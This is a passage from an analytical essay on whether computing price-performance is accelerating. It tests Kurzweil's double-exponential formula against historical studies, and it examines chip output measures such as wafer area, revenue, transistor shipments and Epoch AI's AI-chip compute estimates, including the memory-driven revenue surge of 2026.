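The acceleration could be real even if the formula gets its size wrong. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration in six data series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The series cover data storage, the capacity of communication cables and the speed of computation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five reach back to the nineteenth century, so they span the change from punched cards and mechanical calculators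 to optical disks and supercomputers. Nagy and colleagues kept only the points that beat every earlier one in the same series.

They then fitted four kinds of curve. One was a plain exponential. Another was an exponential with a single kink, where the growth rate changes once, at whatever date fits best. The third was Kurzweil's double exponential. The last was a flexible family of curves for performance *y* at time *t*:

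log *y* = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + β*t*))

Here α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly to zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when performance becomes infinite.

The fits also allowed for errors that persist from one data point to the next. If one technology has an unusually good decade, several neighboring points will lie above the trend, and a simple regression would wrongly treat them as independent evidence.

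In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, and the kinked curve fit better than the plain exponential. A constant growth rate therefore does not fit over a century or more.

Choosing among the alternatives was much harder. Nagy and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The kinked curve scored better than the family with the built-in singularity in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than that family in four. These differences were too small to support a ranking. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be meaningful. Infinite performance is physically impossible, so any curve with a singularity must break down before reaching it.

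This matters because the curves describe the past similarly but give different forecasts. A double exponential predicts ever shorter doubling times. A kinked exponential has a constant rate after the kink, so it can fit a century of apparent acceleration without implying any further speedup. Nagy and colleagues distrusted the kinked curve for forecasting, which is reasonable because a trend that has changed once may change again. They also warned that all their fits describe the data used to make them and may predict new data badly.

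Koh and Magee's series ended before most of the later slowdown, which is a good example of new data. Using only records also hides any stall at the end of a series, because a period in which nobody beats the old record adds no points.

### How S-curves add up

Kurzweil divided the history of computing into five paradigms (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), each of which follows an S-curve. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as the technology nears its limits. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes the standard transistor in modern chips the same way.

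The simplest S-curve comes from the logistic equation, d*n*/d*t* = *an*(1 − *n*/*N*). While *n* is much smaller than the ceiling *N*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and *n* grows exponentially at rate *a*. As *n* approaches *N*, that term shrinks toward zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest when *n* is half of *N*, and around then is a good time for a company that wants to keep growing to move to another technology.

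A series of these curves can form an exponential. Suppose a new technology takes over every 20 years, and each has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so the best available performance doubles every two years on average, even though each technology eventually stalls. The combined curve accelerates if the next thousandfold gains take 15 years and then 11, and slows down if they take 30 and then 45.

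Stacked S-curves therefore show how exponential growth can outlast a technology, but not why the next technology should arrive on time or improve on the last by the same factor. Kurzweil's argument requires successive gains to come faster and faster. He bases this on his theory of feedback and on the historical curve, which itself needs explaining.

Particle accelerators improved as fast as computing for 60 years, but their growth did not speed up. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how, from 1930, each type of accelerator gained energy exponentially until it hit a ceiling and another type replaced it. Together they gained a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, doubling every 1.8 years, and the combined curve was a plain exponential. That pace did not last, and the Large Hadron Collider, which first ran in 2008, still holds the energy record.

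Kurzweil predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would come next. Today's AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits, which he counted as the fifth paradigm of computing, although the memory beside the processor is now stacked. Most of the chips' gains came from rearranging these circuits, and no sixth paradigm has replaced them yet.

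### The argument for trusting the long curve anyway

Defenders of Kurzweil's formula also appeal to S-curves. A study that covers ten or twenty years measures mostly one technology, perhaps in the flat part of its S, so it may underestimate the growth that follows the next jump. They add that anyone who had extrapolated a constant rate over the past century would have been too pessimistic every time. In 2023, some of them cited this argument for expecting far more progress by 2030 than the usual estimates implied. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance rising about 260-fold between 2023 and 2030, compared with 16-fold at a constant 49% a year.

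The historical part of the argument is wrong, because forecasts that assumed a constant growth rate have been too high as well as too low. Extending the 44% annual growth of 1965 to 1975 would have predicted a 38-fold gain by 1985, but the gain was about ninefold on Nordhaus's figures. Extending the 84% annual growth of 1995 to 2006 would have missed by even more.

A point far below the long curve can also look as if it lies on it, because the chart's vertical axis covers more than twenty powers of ten and a hundredfold gap takes up less than a tenth of the height. AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card launched in 2023, does 21.5 trillion operations a second and cost $270, or about 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. Defenders have offered this card as evidence that the trend continues, but the formula's value for that year is more than 100 times higher.

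Some critics object that a double exponential has no theory behind it and that transistors can't become smaller than atoms. Defenders partly answer the second objection by pointing out that the curve tracks price, which can fall through cheaper manufacturing or thinner profit margins even if chips stop getting faster. But thinner margins can lower prices only so much. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on $61 billion of revenue. Giving up all of that profit would have roughly halved its prices once, and the formula requires another halving every eleven months. AMD had almost no profit to give up, with an operating profit of $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue.

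Results since 2023 don't support the case for a speed-up either. By Epoch AI's figures, the performance that an average dollar bought rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while the formula gives a rise of more than eightfold. Price-performance would have to rise about 16,000-fold from its average at the end of 2025, or roughly tenfold every year, to reach the formula's value for 2030. A new kind of computer could conceivably do that, but the history of the curve is no reason to expect one by 2030.

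### Which machines and which years

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi made a more basic criticism of such trends. He argued that Moore's law had no end in sight because it had never been valid. In his view, people kept changing what the law was about and then chose data to suit the latest version. One of Tuomi's examples is Moore's own 1975 update. The last point in that update was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components but treated in his calculations as having 64,000, very close to the 65,000 he had forecast in 1965. By 1979, Moore's line represented the most complex chip that technology allowed, and most of the Intel chips on his chart were 10 to 1,000 times less complex than the line indicated.

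Kurzweil replied that Tuomi was trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)". As a counterexample, he compared two computers from his own experience. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion.

Tuomi had never said that progress was linear. According to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a later analysis of the dispute by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. This seems right. Kurzweil's example also doesn't settle the question Tuomi raised, because his two machines imply an average doubling time of around a year and a half but can't show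 whether growth was steady or accelerating.

MIRI's own examples show that the trend depends heavily on the measure. The capacity of memory chips doubled every 18 months for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and took four years to double after 2006. Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, then rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Kurzweil's 2005 book relied on an industry projection of processor clock speeds up to 2016 that proved far too high. But when MIRI extended Koh and Magee's series for computation per dollar with newer processors, the exponential trend continued.

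Choosing only the best machines can also hide a slowdown in one type of chip. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson's updated version of Kurzweil's chart, reports a 10^21-fold improvement in computation per dollar, an average doubling time of 1.8 years, with a note that thousands of machines below the line are not plotted, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. When progress in ordinary processors slowed, the chart switched to graphics processors and then to chips designed for neural networks. The final point is a forecast for 2026.

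This is a fair way to show what the best hardware can do, but part of the rise comes from specialization. The newest machines are on the chart because of their performance on 8-bit arithmetic for AI, and they would be a poor choice for many jobs that the older ones did. For buyers whose programs can't use the new chips, the trend has been much slower, as seen in the figures for ordinary processors after 2015.

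The choice of starting date may matter most. Kurzweil's formula rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, followed by rapid growth, in the 2001 version of his study. The disagreement may come partly from his inclusion of operating costs, which were a large part of the cost of calculating with a slow machine. If costs hardly fell before the war and fell quickly afterward, any smooth curve through both periods has to bend upward, even if growth after the war was steady.

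Starting in 1945 removes that effect. Price-performance grew about as fast in the first postwar decade as it did on average from 1945 to 2006. Since 2023, the price-performance of AI chips has grown slightly more slowly than that average, while Kurzweil's formula gives growth of about 120% a year for the same period.

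## How the output of chips has grown

How fast chip output has grown depends heavily on how it is measured. The area of silicon that factories process has grown by a few percent a year, while the computing power of the AI chips they ship has lately more than doubled every year. Revenue and the number of transistors have grown at rates in between, except in 2026, when revenue jumped for reasons largely unrelated to output.

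| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area | 2000–2025 | 3.5% |
| Revenue | 1968–2002 | 14% |
| Revenue | 2002–2024 | 7% |
| Revenue | 2026 (forecast) | 127% |
| Transistors shipped | 1968–2002 | nearly 80% |
| Transistors shipped | 2002–2014 | nearly 60% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2023 | about 500% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | since 2024 | 150% |

### Revenue and transistors since 1968

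In his 2003 conference talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore compared the industry's revenue with his own estimate of the number of transistors it shipped. Between 1968 and 2002, revenue rose about 80-fold, or 14% a year, while transistor shipments rose about 300 million-fold, to nearly 10^18 a year. Moore estimated that the world printed about as many characters each year, counting every newspaper, book and photocopy, and that a transistor sold for about as much as a printed character in the Sunday *New York Times*.

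Dividing revenue by shipments gives the average price of a transistor, which fell from about a dollar to 0.2 millionths of a dollar, halving about every eighteen months. The figures are rounded but roughly consistent. Selling 300 million times as many transistors at a five-millionth of the price would raise revenue 60-fold, compared with the 80-fold rise he reported.

Revenue was therefore a very poor guide to output in those decades, because falling prices hid most of the growth. Revenue also fluctuated much more than output. Intel laid off a third of its workforce in 1974 and again in the slump of 1984–85, yet Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, remarked that the curve of transistors shipped had none of the bumps and wiggles of the revenue curve. The industry seems to have kept shipping more transistors in bad years, but for less money.

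Growth in both measures has since slowed. For a stretch in the 1970s, each year's production of transistors exceeded everything the industry had made before. By 2006 Moore was describing the pace as slower but still good. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson put production in 2014 at about 2.5 × 10^20 transistors, at least 250 times Moore's figure for 2002. This implies growth of nearly 60% a year, although the two estimates were made a decade apart and may count memory chips differently. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, or WSTS (2025), which collects sales figures from chip makers, counted $631 billion in revenue in 2024, about four and a half times the total for 2002.

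### The area of silicon

A factory can ship more transistors by processing more silicon or by fitting more transistors on each square inch. Nearly all the growth in transistor output has come from greater density.

SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, reports that chip makers bought 12,973 million square inches of blank wafers in 2025, up 5.8% from the year before. That is equivalent to about 118 million 300-millimeter wafers. The total for 2000 was about 5,550 million square inches, so area grew 3.5% a year over those 25 years. Because 2000 was a boom year and 2025 was still below the 2022 record, other years would give a slightly different rate, but no reasonable choice would bring it close to the growth in transistors.

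The growth in transistor shipments is thus mostly Moore's law in the narrow sense, the growth in transistors per chip. Multiplying cheaper computation by transistor shipments would count the improvement that made transistors cheap twice. Wafer area excludes that improvement, so it comes much closer to measuring how many more chips are made. By that measure, the industry has grown about as fast as the world economy.

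Area is also an imperfect measure, because a square inch of cheap power switches counts the same as a square inch of AI processors. Almost all the value comes from what the factory does to the silicon. Blank wafers cost $11.4 billion in 2025, or less than 90 cents a square inch, while the chips sold that year brought in about $61 for each square inch of wafer shipped.

### Why revenue misleads in 2026

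WSTS expects chip sales of $1.80 trillion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). That would be growth of 126.6% from $796 billion in 2025, far above anything in the long record. The forecast is unlikely to be far off, because most of the year has passed. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) reports sales of $702 billion in the first half, and Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) reports $517.7 billion in the third quarter alone.

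Chip sales rose 102% in the first half of 2026, but factory output grew far less. Wafer shipments were 10% higher than a year earlier, with SEMI reporting increases of 13.1% in the first quarter and 7.4% in the second. Chip sales per square inch of wafer were about $103, compared with $56 a year before.

Memory accounts for most of the difference. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 344.8%, to $1.02 trillion, which would be nearly four-fifths of the whole industry's increase. The 2025 figures in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) make it possible to take memory out:

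- Total sales go from $795.6 billion to $1,803.2 billion, a rise of 126.6%.
- Memory goes from $230.0 billion to $1,023.3 billion, a rise of 344.8%.
- Everything else goes from $565.6 billion to $779.9 billion, a rise of 38%.

Logic chips, which include AI processors, are expected to grow 55%. When logic chips are also excluded, the remainder (analog chips, sensors, microprocessors and so on) grows about 19%.

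Nobody publishes a clean split of memory revenue into price and volume, but forecasts put limits on it. In April the market researcher Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to reach 2.9 times its 2025 level, with average prices up 125% for DRAM and 234% for NAND flash, which is used for storage. If all memory prices rose 125%, the volume sold would grow about 30%, and if they all rose 234%, it would fall about 12%. The true change in volume should lie between these limits, and at either limit higher prices explain most of the increase in revenue.

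The sales forecasts for 2026 also rose mainly because buyers would pay more for the existing supply of memory. In December 2025, WSTS expected sales of $975 billion. It raised this to $1.51 trillion in June and to $1.80 trillion a year after the first forecast. Memory made up almost 90% of the total revision, and memory makers can't have added that much production within the year, because a new factory takes longer than that to build.

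Even the 38% growth without memory probably overstates the growth in output. AI processors have large profit margins, so a shift in sales toward them raises revenue more than it raises the number of chips or the area of silicon. The estimate has also been changing. WSTS's June forecast implied only 25% growth outside memory, and in August Gartner expected 22%.

For 2027, WSTS forecasts sales of $2.60 trillion, a further rise of 44.1%, with more than $1.5 trillion from memory. Six months earlier, its forecast for the same year was $1.91 trillion. Much of the forecast rests on a guess about how long the memory shortage will last. If memory prices fell back in 2028, revenue could shrink even if factories made more chips than ever.

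### Computing power sold

Epoch AI measures computing power directly, in H100-equivalents, but only for AI chips. Its data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and leave out ordinary processors, phones and gaming cards. AI chips are a fast-growing kind of computing, so total computing power has presumably grown more slowly.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, show that sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. Sales of the H100 and H200 rose thirteenfold over the same period and made up four-fifths of the total by the end. Buyers spent much more money but got hardly any more performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, inflation-adjusted quarterly spending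 on AI chips quadrupled from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the last.

The same January page gave a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which has been widely used but is now out of date. It measures something different in two respects, so it isn't exactly wrong.

First, it averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth since. Second, it describes the accumulated total, while the newer figure describes what manufacturers sell each quarter. A total that starts from almost nothing grows faster at first than sales do. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5, growing sixfold once and then 2.5-fold twice. The total is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. Its growth rate falls toward 2.5-fold but is still higher than that years after the surge has ended.

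The growth rate in the January data may also be too high because estimates for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in the first quarter of 2024, when those three companies account for a quarter of the computing power sold. All three had sold AI chips before then, so some of the apparent growth in that quarter comes from adding them to the database.

Over a four-year forecast, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies output by about 119, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by 39. The lower rate is also closer to earlier growth. In an older estimate, Epoch AI put growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which suggests that 2023 was an exceptional year and that growth has since returned to near its previous trend. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect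 a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

These estimates are indirect, because most companies don't disclose how many AI chips they sell. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) use a different method for nearly every company. For Nvidia and AMD they divide revenue by an estimated average price. For Google they start from the revenue its partner Broadcom reports, and model what each chip costs to make. For Amazon they assume that two large data center sites, with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, hold about half of all those in use. For Huawei they rely on outside analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000 chips, while You and colleagues settled on about 800,000.

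Epoch AI says most of the resulting ranges extend to a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. An error of that size matters less for a growth rate than for a level, provided it stays the same from year to year. But the error in the Nvidia estimate could change. If Nvidia raised its prices and the estimated price lagged behind, dividing revenue by the old price would overstate the number of chips made. This is a milder form of the problem with 2026 revenue, and it is relevant now because the cost of memory is pushing up the price of everything that contains it.

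By January 2026, the chips sold totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Not all of them were running, because the total includes chips that buyers had received but not yet installed.

### Capacity for running AI agents

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which is often not what limits an AI system. To produce each piece of text, a language model has to fetch its parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. That record can become very long for an AI agent, which works through a long task in many steps. The arithmetic units then spend much of their time waiting for data, so a chip with faster memory gets more done even if its rated speed is the same. Large models also have to be spread over many chips, so the links between chips matter too.

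Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by an index that Jason Li built to cover memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated arithmetic could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This gain in output is real, but the usual unit doesn't measure it, and it may be the number that matters most to companies that sell the use of agents. However, it covers only one year, and the gap will probably narrow, because better memory helps a chip much less once memory is no longer the bottleneck.

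### New factories and borrowed capacity

The computing power sold in AI chips can grow in three ways. The industry can process more silicon, give AI chips a larger share of it, or get more computation out of each square inch. The total growth factor is the product of these three factors.

The third has contributed surprisingly little. Nvidia's B200 consists of two dies, each about as large as the H100's single die, and is rated at about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Performance per square inch of processor therefore improved by only about 15% from one generation to the next. Some other companies' chips probably improved more, but for output to grow 2.5-fold a year, the area of silicon going into AI processors must have roughly doubled every year, while total wafer area grew 5.8% in 2025.

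Most of the additional silicon came from AI taking a larger share of chip production. The production lines that make AI processors can also make processors for phones and PCs, and memory makers can choose which customers to serve. Some of the additional silicon came from new factories, because capacity for the most advanced chips has grown faster than total wafer area, which includes many older and simpler products. No public data series precisely separates the contribution of new factories from that of the larger share.

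Spending on AI chips provides a rough check. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold rise. Over the same two years, the whole chip industry's revenue grew by half. AI chips' share of that revenue rose from about 7% to about 25%, which accounts for a factor of 3.3 in the fivefold rise. The percentages are approximate because the 2023 figure leaves out three of the companies and the price of an AI chip includes the memory packaged with it.

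A share that doubles every year soon reaches its limit of 100%. Suppose AI chips take 10 of every 100 wafers, their number doubles each year, and total production grows 6% a year.

| Year | All wafers | Wafers for AI | Wafers for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 106 | 20 | 86 |
| 2 | 112 | 40 | 72 |
| 3 | 119 | 80 | 39 |
| 4 | 126 | 160 | impossible |

For the first year or two, the rest of the economy is barely affected. In the third year it loses almost half of its remaining supply, and in the fourth AI would need more wafers than exist. Starting from 5% instead of 10% would delay this by only one year.

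The shift should slow well before that point. As the supply of chips for phones, PCs and cars shrinks, manufacturers of those products bid more for what is left, and moving another wafer to AI becomes less profitable. The rise in memory prices in 2026 looks like an early case of this. The shift also adds less to the world's total computing power than to the AI series, because some of the wafers' capacity would otherwise have gone to phone or PC processors.

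Gartner's August forecast puts AI data centers at 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and a little over 53% by 2030. Its category is broader than AI processors, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the 25% above. The forecast implies that the share will grow 1.45-fold in four years, or about 10% a year, whereas the share of AI chips grew more than 80% a year between 2023 and 2025.

After that, growth has to come from better chips and more factories, and the industry is investing in factories. SEMI reported in December that sales of chip-making equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier. In July, it forecast sales of $165.9 billion for 2026 and $229 billion for 2028, an increase of about 17% a year. Some of that money replaces old machines or pays for more expensive ones. In October 2025, before most of the memory boom, SEMI forecast that wafer shipments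 would reach 15,485 million square inches in 2028, growing about 6% a year from 2025. Even if production eventually grew as fast as spending on equipment, it would take more than four years to double, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been doubling every nine months.

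## Multiplying falling cost by growing output

By definition, the computing power that buyers acquire in a year equals the performance a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars they spend. If chips deliver 100 million operations per second for each dollar and buyers spend $1 million, they get 100 trillion operations per second. If the cost of computing falls exponentially while spending rises exponentially, the computing power acquired each year also grows exponentially, at a higher rate than either performance per dollar or spending.

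### Two exponentials make a third

Let performance per dollar start at *A* and grow at the continuous rate *a*, and let spending start at *B* and grow at the rate *b*. After *t* years, the computing power sold per year is

*A*e^(*at*) × *B*e^(*bt*) = *AB*e^((*a* + *b*)*t*)

The yearly growth factors of spending and of computation per dollar multiply, so their logarithms, the continuous growth rates, add. Suppose the cost of computation halves every two years and spending grows 15% a year. Computing power then grows by a factor of 1.41 × 1.15 = 1.63 a year and doubles about every 17 months, compared with every two years from falling cost alone or every five years from spending alone. After ten years, a dollar buys 32 times as much computation, spending has quadrupled, and total computing power has grown about 130-fold.

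Adding the percentages would give 56% a year instead of 63%, because the sum leaves out the improvement in the chips that the extra dollars buy. Doublings per year can be added, with falling cost contributing half a doubling and growth in spending about a fifth.

Multiplying two exponentials gives a faster exponential, which is a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart. More exponential factors would make the line steeper, but the total would remain finite at every date because a product of finite numbers is finite. This holds even if one factor is double-exponential. Multiplication therefore can't produce a singularity unless at least one factor reaches infinity by itself, which can't happen at a constant growth rate. This calculation assumes both rates stay constant, but they could change if higher spending speeds up the fall in cost.

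### Which factors belong together

The total can be split in several ways, as long as the units cancel.

| First factor | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | Dollars spent | Computing power sold |
| Performance per chip | Chips sold | Computing power sold |
| Transistors per square inch | Square inches of silicon | Transistors made |

In the broad sense, Moore's law describes the falling cost of computation, so total computing power is computation per dollar multiplied by spending. In the narrow sense, it describes the number of components per chip, which is multiplied by the number of chips. This second product is a number of transistors, so it must also be multiplied by performance per transistor to give computing power.

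The economists DeLong and Summers (2001) used a version of the second pair in *The 'New Economy'*, with whole computers in place of chips. They estimated that at the end of the 1950s the world had about 2,000 computers, averaging 10,000 instructions per second. By 2001 it had perhaps 300 million, each running around 300 million instructions per second. Total computing power had grown 4.5 billion-fold, from 20 million instructions per second to 90 quadrillion.

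DeLong and Summers estimated that total computing power grew at a continuous rate of 56% a year over 40 years, which is 74% compounded annually. The number of computers grew 35% a year and the speed of the average computer 29%. Their inputs were only rough orders of magnitude, but errors in them have little effect on the annual rate over such a long period. If the total increase were ten times larger or smaller, annual growth would still be between 65% and 85%.

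The speed of the average computer grew much more slowly than price-performance, which rose nearly 60% a year over about the same decades on Nordhaus's figures, because much of the progress went into making computers cheaper instead of faster. Multiplying price-performance by the number of computers would therefore overstate the growth of total computing power, giving about 113% a year instead of 74%. After 40 years the total would be some 3,000 times too high. These figures imply that the price of the average computer fell by the same factor, which is plausible for a shift from mainframes to personal computers.

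The same mistake gives too low an answer for AI chips, because their prices have risen. From Nvidia's P100 to its H100, for example, the price rose sixfold, so the answer would be too low by a factor of six.

Multiplying performance per dollar by the number of transistors counts the same progress twice. With Moore's figures for 1968 to 2002, multiplying the fall in transistor prices by the growth in shipments would give a more than quadrillion-fold increase, five million times the growth in shipments alone.

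A price rise can also mislead, because it raises spending and lowers performance per dollar. If a chip maker raises every price by 17% and sells the same chips, buyers spend 17% more, each dollar buys about 15% less, and the computing power sold does not change. An analyst who updates the spending figure but keeps the old trend in performance per dollar will report growth that never happened. This error would be very large in 2026, because most of the forecast 127% growth in chip revenue comes from higher memory prices. Combining that growth with the 49% annual gain in AI chips' price-performance would give a 3.4-fold rise in computing power, but the 49% figure covers only AI processors sold up to the end of 2025.

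The gain per dollar and the growth in spending need to be measured in the same kind of dollars, either both adjusted for inflation or both unadjusted. The 49% is adjusted for inflation, and Epoch AI puts the unadjusted gain at 45% a year. Multiplying the 49% by spending that includes inflation would count inflation as extra computing power.

### AI chips in 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly figures provide the data for this calculation. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars. Multiplying the two gives the computing power sold, in billions of dollars' worth of H100s at that price.

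| Chip | Spending, Q4 2024 | Performance per dollar | Product | Spending, Q4 2025 | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.02 | 0.32 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 19.62 | 0.90 | 17.7 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 7.70 | 1.72 | 13.2 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | – | – | – | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.78 | 4.26 | 3.3 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
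| Google TPU v6e | 0.73 | 5.72 | 4.2 | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 5.68 | 1.75 | 9.9 | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| All | 38.53 | 1.29 | 49.6 | 60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

Average performance per dollar rose 1.81-fold and spending rose 1.56-fold, so the computing power sold rose 2.82-fold, from the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s to 5.4 million. Measured in logarithms, performance per dollar accounts for 57% of the growth and spending for 43%.

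Hardly any of the price-performance gain came from individual chips getting cheaper. The GB200's price-performance improved by only 2%, and that was due to inflation, because Epoch AI uses a single price for it. The average rose because buyers moved to better chips, especially the GB300, which went from nothing to more than half of spending.

The split between the two factors varies a lot from year to year. In the previous year, performance per dollar rose 1.44-fold and spending 2.5-fold, although some of the rise in spending came from adding companies to the database. Calculating one factor from published trends is also risky. Epoch AI now estimates that computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and performance per dollar 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second suggests that spending grew 68% a year, but the two trends cover different periods and use different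 units. In the quarterly figures, spending grew 56% during 2025.

Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold grew much more slowly than their total computing power. According to data Epoch AI published in January 2026, the number sold rose 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million, while total computing power rose 2.86-fold, because the average chip went from 0.60 to 1.44 H100-equivalents, a 2.39-fold gain.

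On this split, nearly all the growth seems to come from better technology, but the typical chip also became bigger. Nvidia's Blackwell processors contain two large dies where the H100 has one, and Amazon's weak first-generation Trainium chips dropped out of the figures. Measuring output in square inches of silicon would attribute much more of the growth to output and less to performance, without changing the total. How much of the growth comes from Moore's law and how much from chip output therefore depends on how output is measured.

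The figures behind the table also imply that the total grew about 3.4-fold between those same third quarters, compared with 2.86-fold in the January data. The main reason is that Nvidia's newest chip has about 3.8 times the H100's performance in the table's figures, but 2.5 times in the January data. The new chip is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which a count of 8-bit operations leaves out. Epoch AI has also revised some of its sales estimates since January.

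### From yearly sales to the installed stock

The identity gives the computing power sold in a period. To get the installed stock, start with last year's stock, subtract what owners retire and add the new output:

stock this year = (1 − *d*) × stock last year + output this year

Here *d* is the share of old computing power that owners retire each year. Suppose that in two industries output grows 2.5-fold a year and owners retire 20% of the stock each year. One industry starts with almost no stock, and the other starts with a stock ten times its yearly output.

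| Year | Output | Stock, starting at 1 | Growth factor | Stock, starting at 10 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.30 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 2.69 | 14.7 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 2.56 | 27.3 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 57.3 | 2.52 | 60.9 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 143 | 2.51 | 146 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 244 | 359 | 2.50 | 361 | 2.47 |

The growth rates of both stocks approach that of output, one from above and the other from below. The old stock shrinks by a fifth each year while output multiplies, so its starting size hardly matters after a few years. Until then, a large old stock can keep the total growing slowly even when output is growing very fast. It can also make growth seem to be speeding up, as in the second stock, whose growth factor rises every year even though output grows at a constant rate.

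AI chips resemble the industry that started from nothing. In Epoch AI's January data, the total sold since 2022 grew 4.8-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2024, while quarterly sales grew 3.5-fold. Over the next year they grew 3.3-fold and 2.9-fold, a much smaller gap. The 2024 figures are somewhat too high because the database added companies that year. The world's total computing power, which includes phones, PCs and ordinary servers, probably behaves more like the industry with a large old stock.

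In the long run, retirement reduces the size of the stock but not its growth rate. If output grows by a factor *g* each year and owners retire a fraction *d* of the stock each year, the stock settles at *g*/(*g* − 1 + *d*) times yearly output. For *g* = 2.5, that is 1.67 years' worth of output if owners retire nothing and 1.47 if they retire 20% a year, which is only 12% less. If output grew just 5% a year, the same retirement rate would cut the stock from 21 years' worth of output to 4.2.

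If every AI chip ran for exactly five years and output grew 2.5-fold a year, retired chips would make up only 1% of all computing power ever sold. Older hardware becomes a small share of the total long before it wears out. In a separate series for Nvidia chips only, Epoch AI finds that older generations tend to make up less than half of total computing power about four years after they are introduced.

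Installed capacity can also sit idle. DeLong (2000), in *What Went Right in the 1990s?*, remarked that users had once scheduled jobs to keep expensive processors busy, but most processors now did nothing or ran "Solitaire or screensavers". As computation gets cheaper, owners can waste more of it, so useful work may grow more slowly than capacity.

### The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

The most thorough attempt to add up the world's computing power is an inventory by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) estimated that general-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (2012) revised that figure up to 61% and found that the capacity of application-specific computers grew 86% a year.

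General-purpose computers are those a person can direct to different tasks, including PCs, servers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. The application-specific group covers only three kinds of chip built into other equipment: graphics processors, signal processors and the microcontrollers in things like cars and microwaves. The inventory drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computation. It measures the most that all installed machines could do if they ran all the time.

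Total capacity rose 81% a year, from 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to about 2 × 10^20 in 2007. *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…* (Hilbert, 2014) splits this growth into the number of devices and the performance of each. The table gives annual percentage growth.

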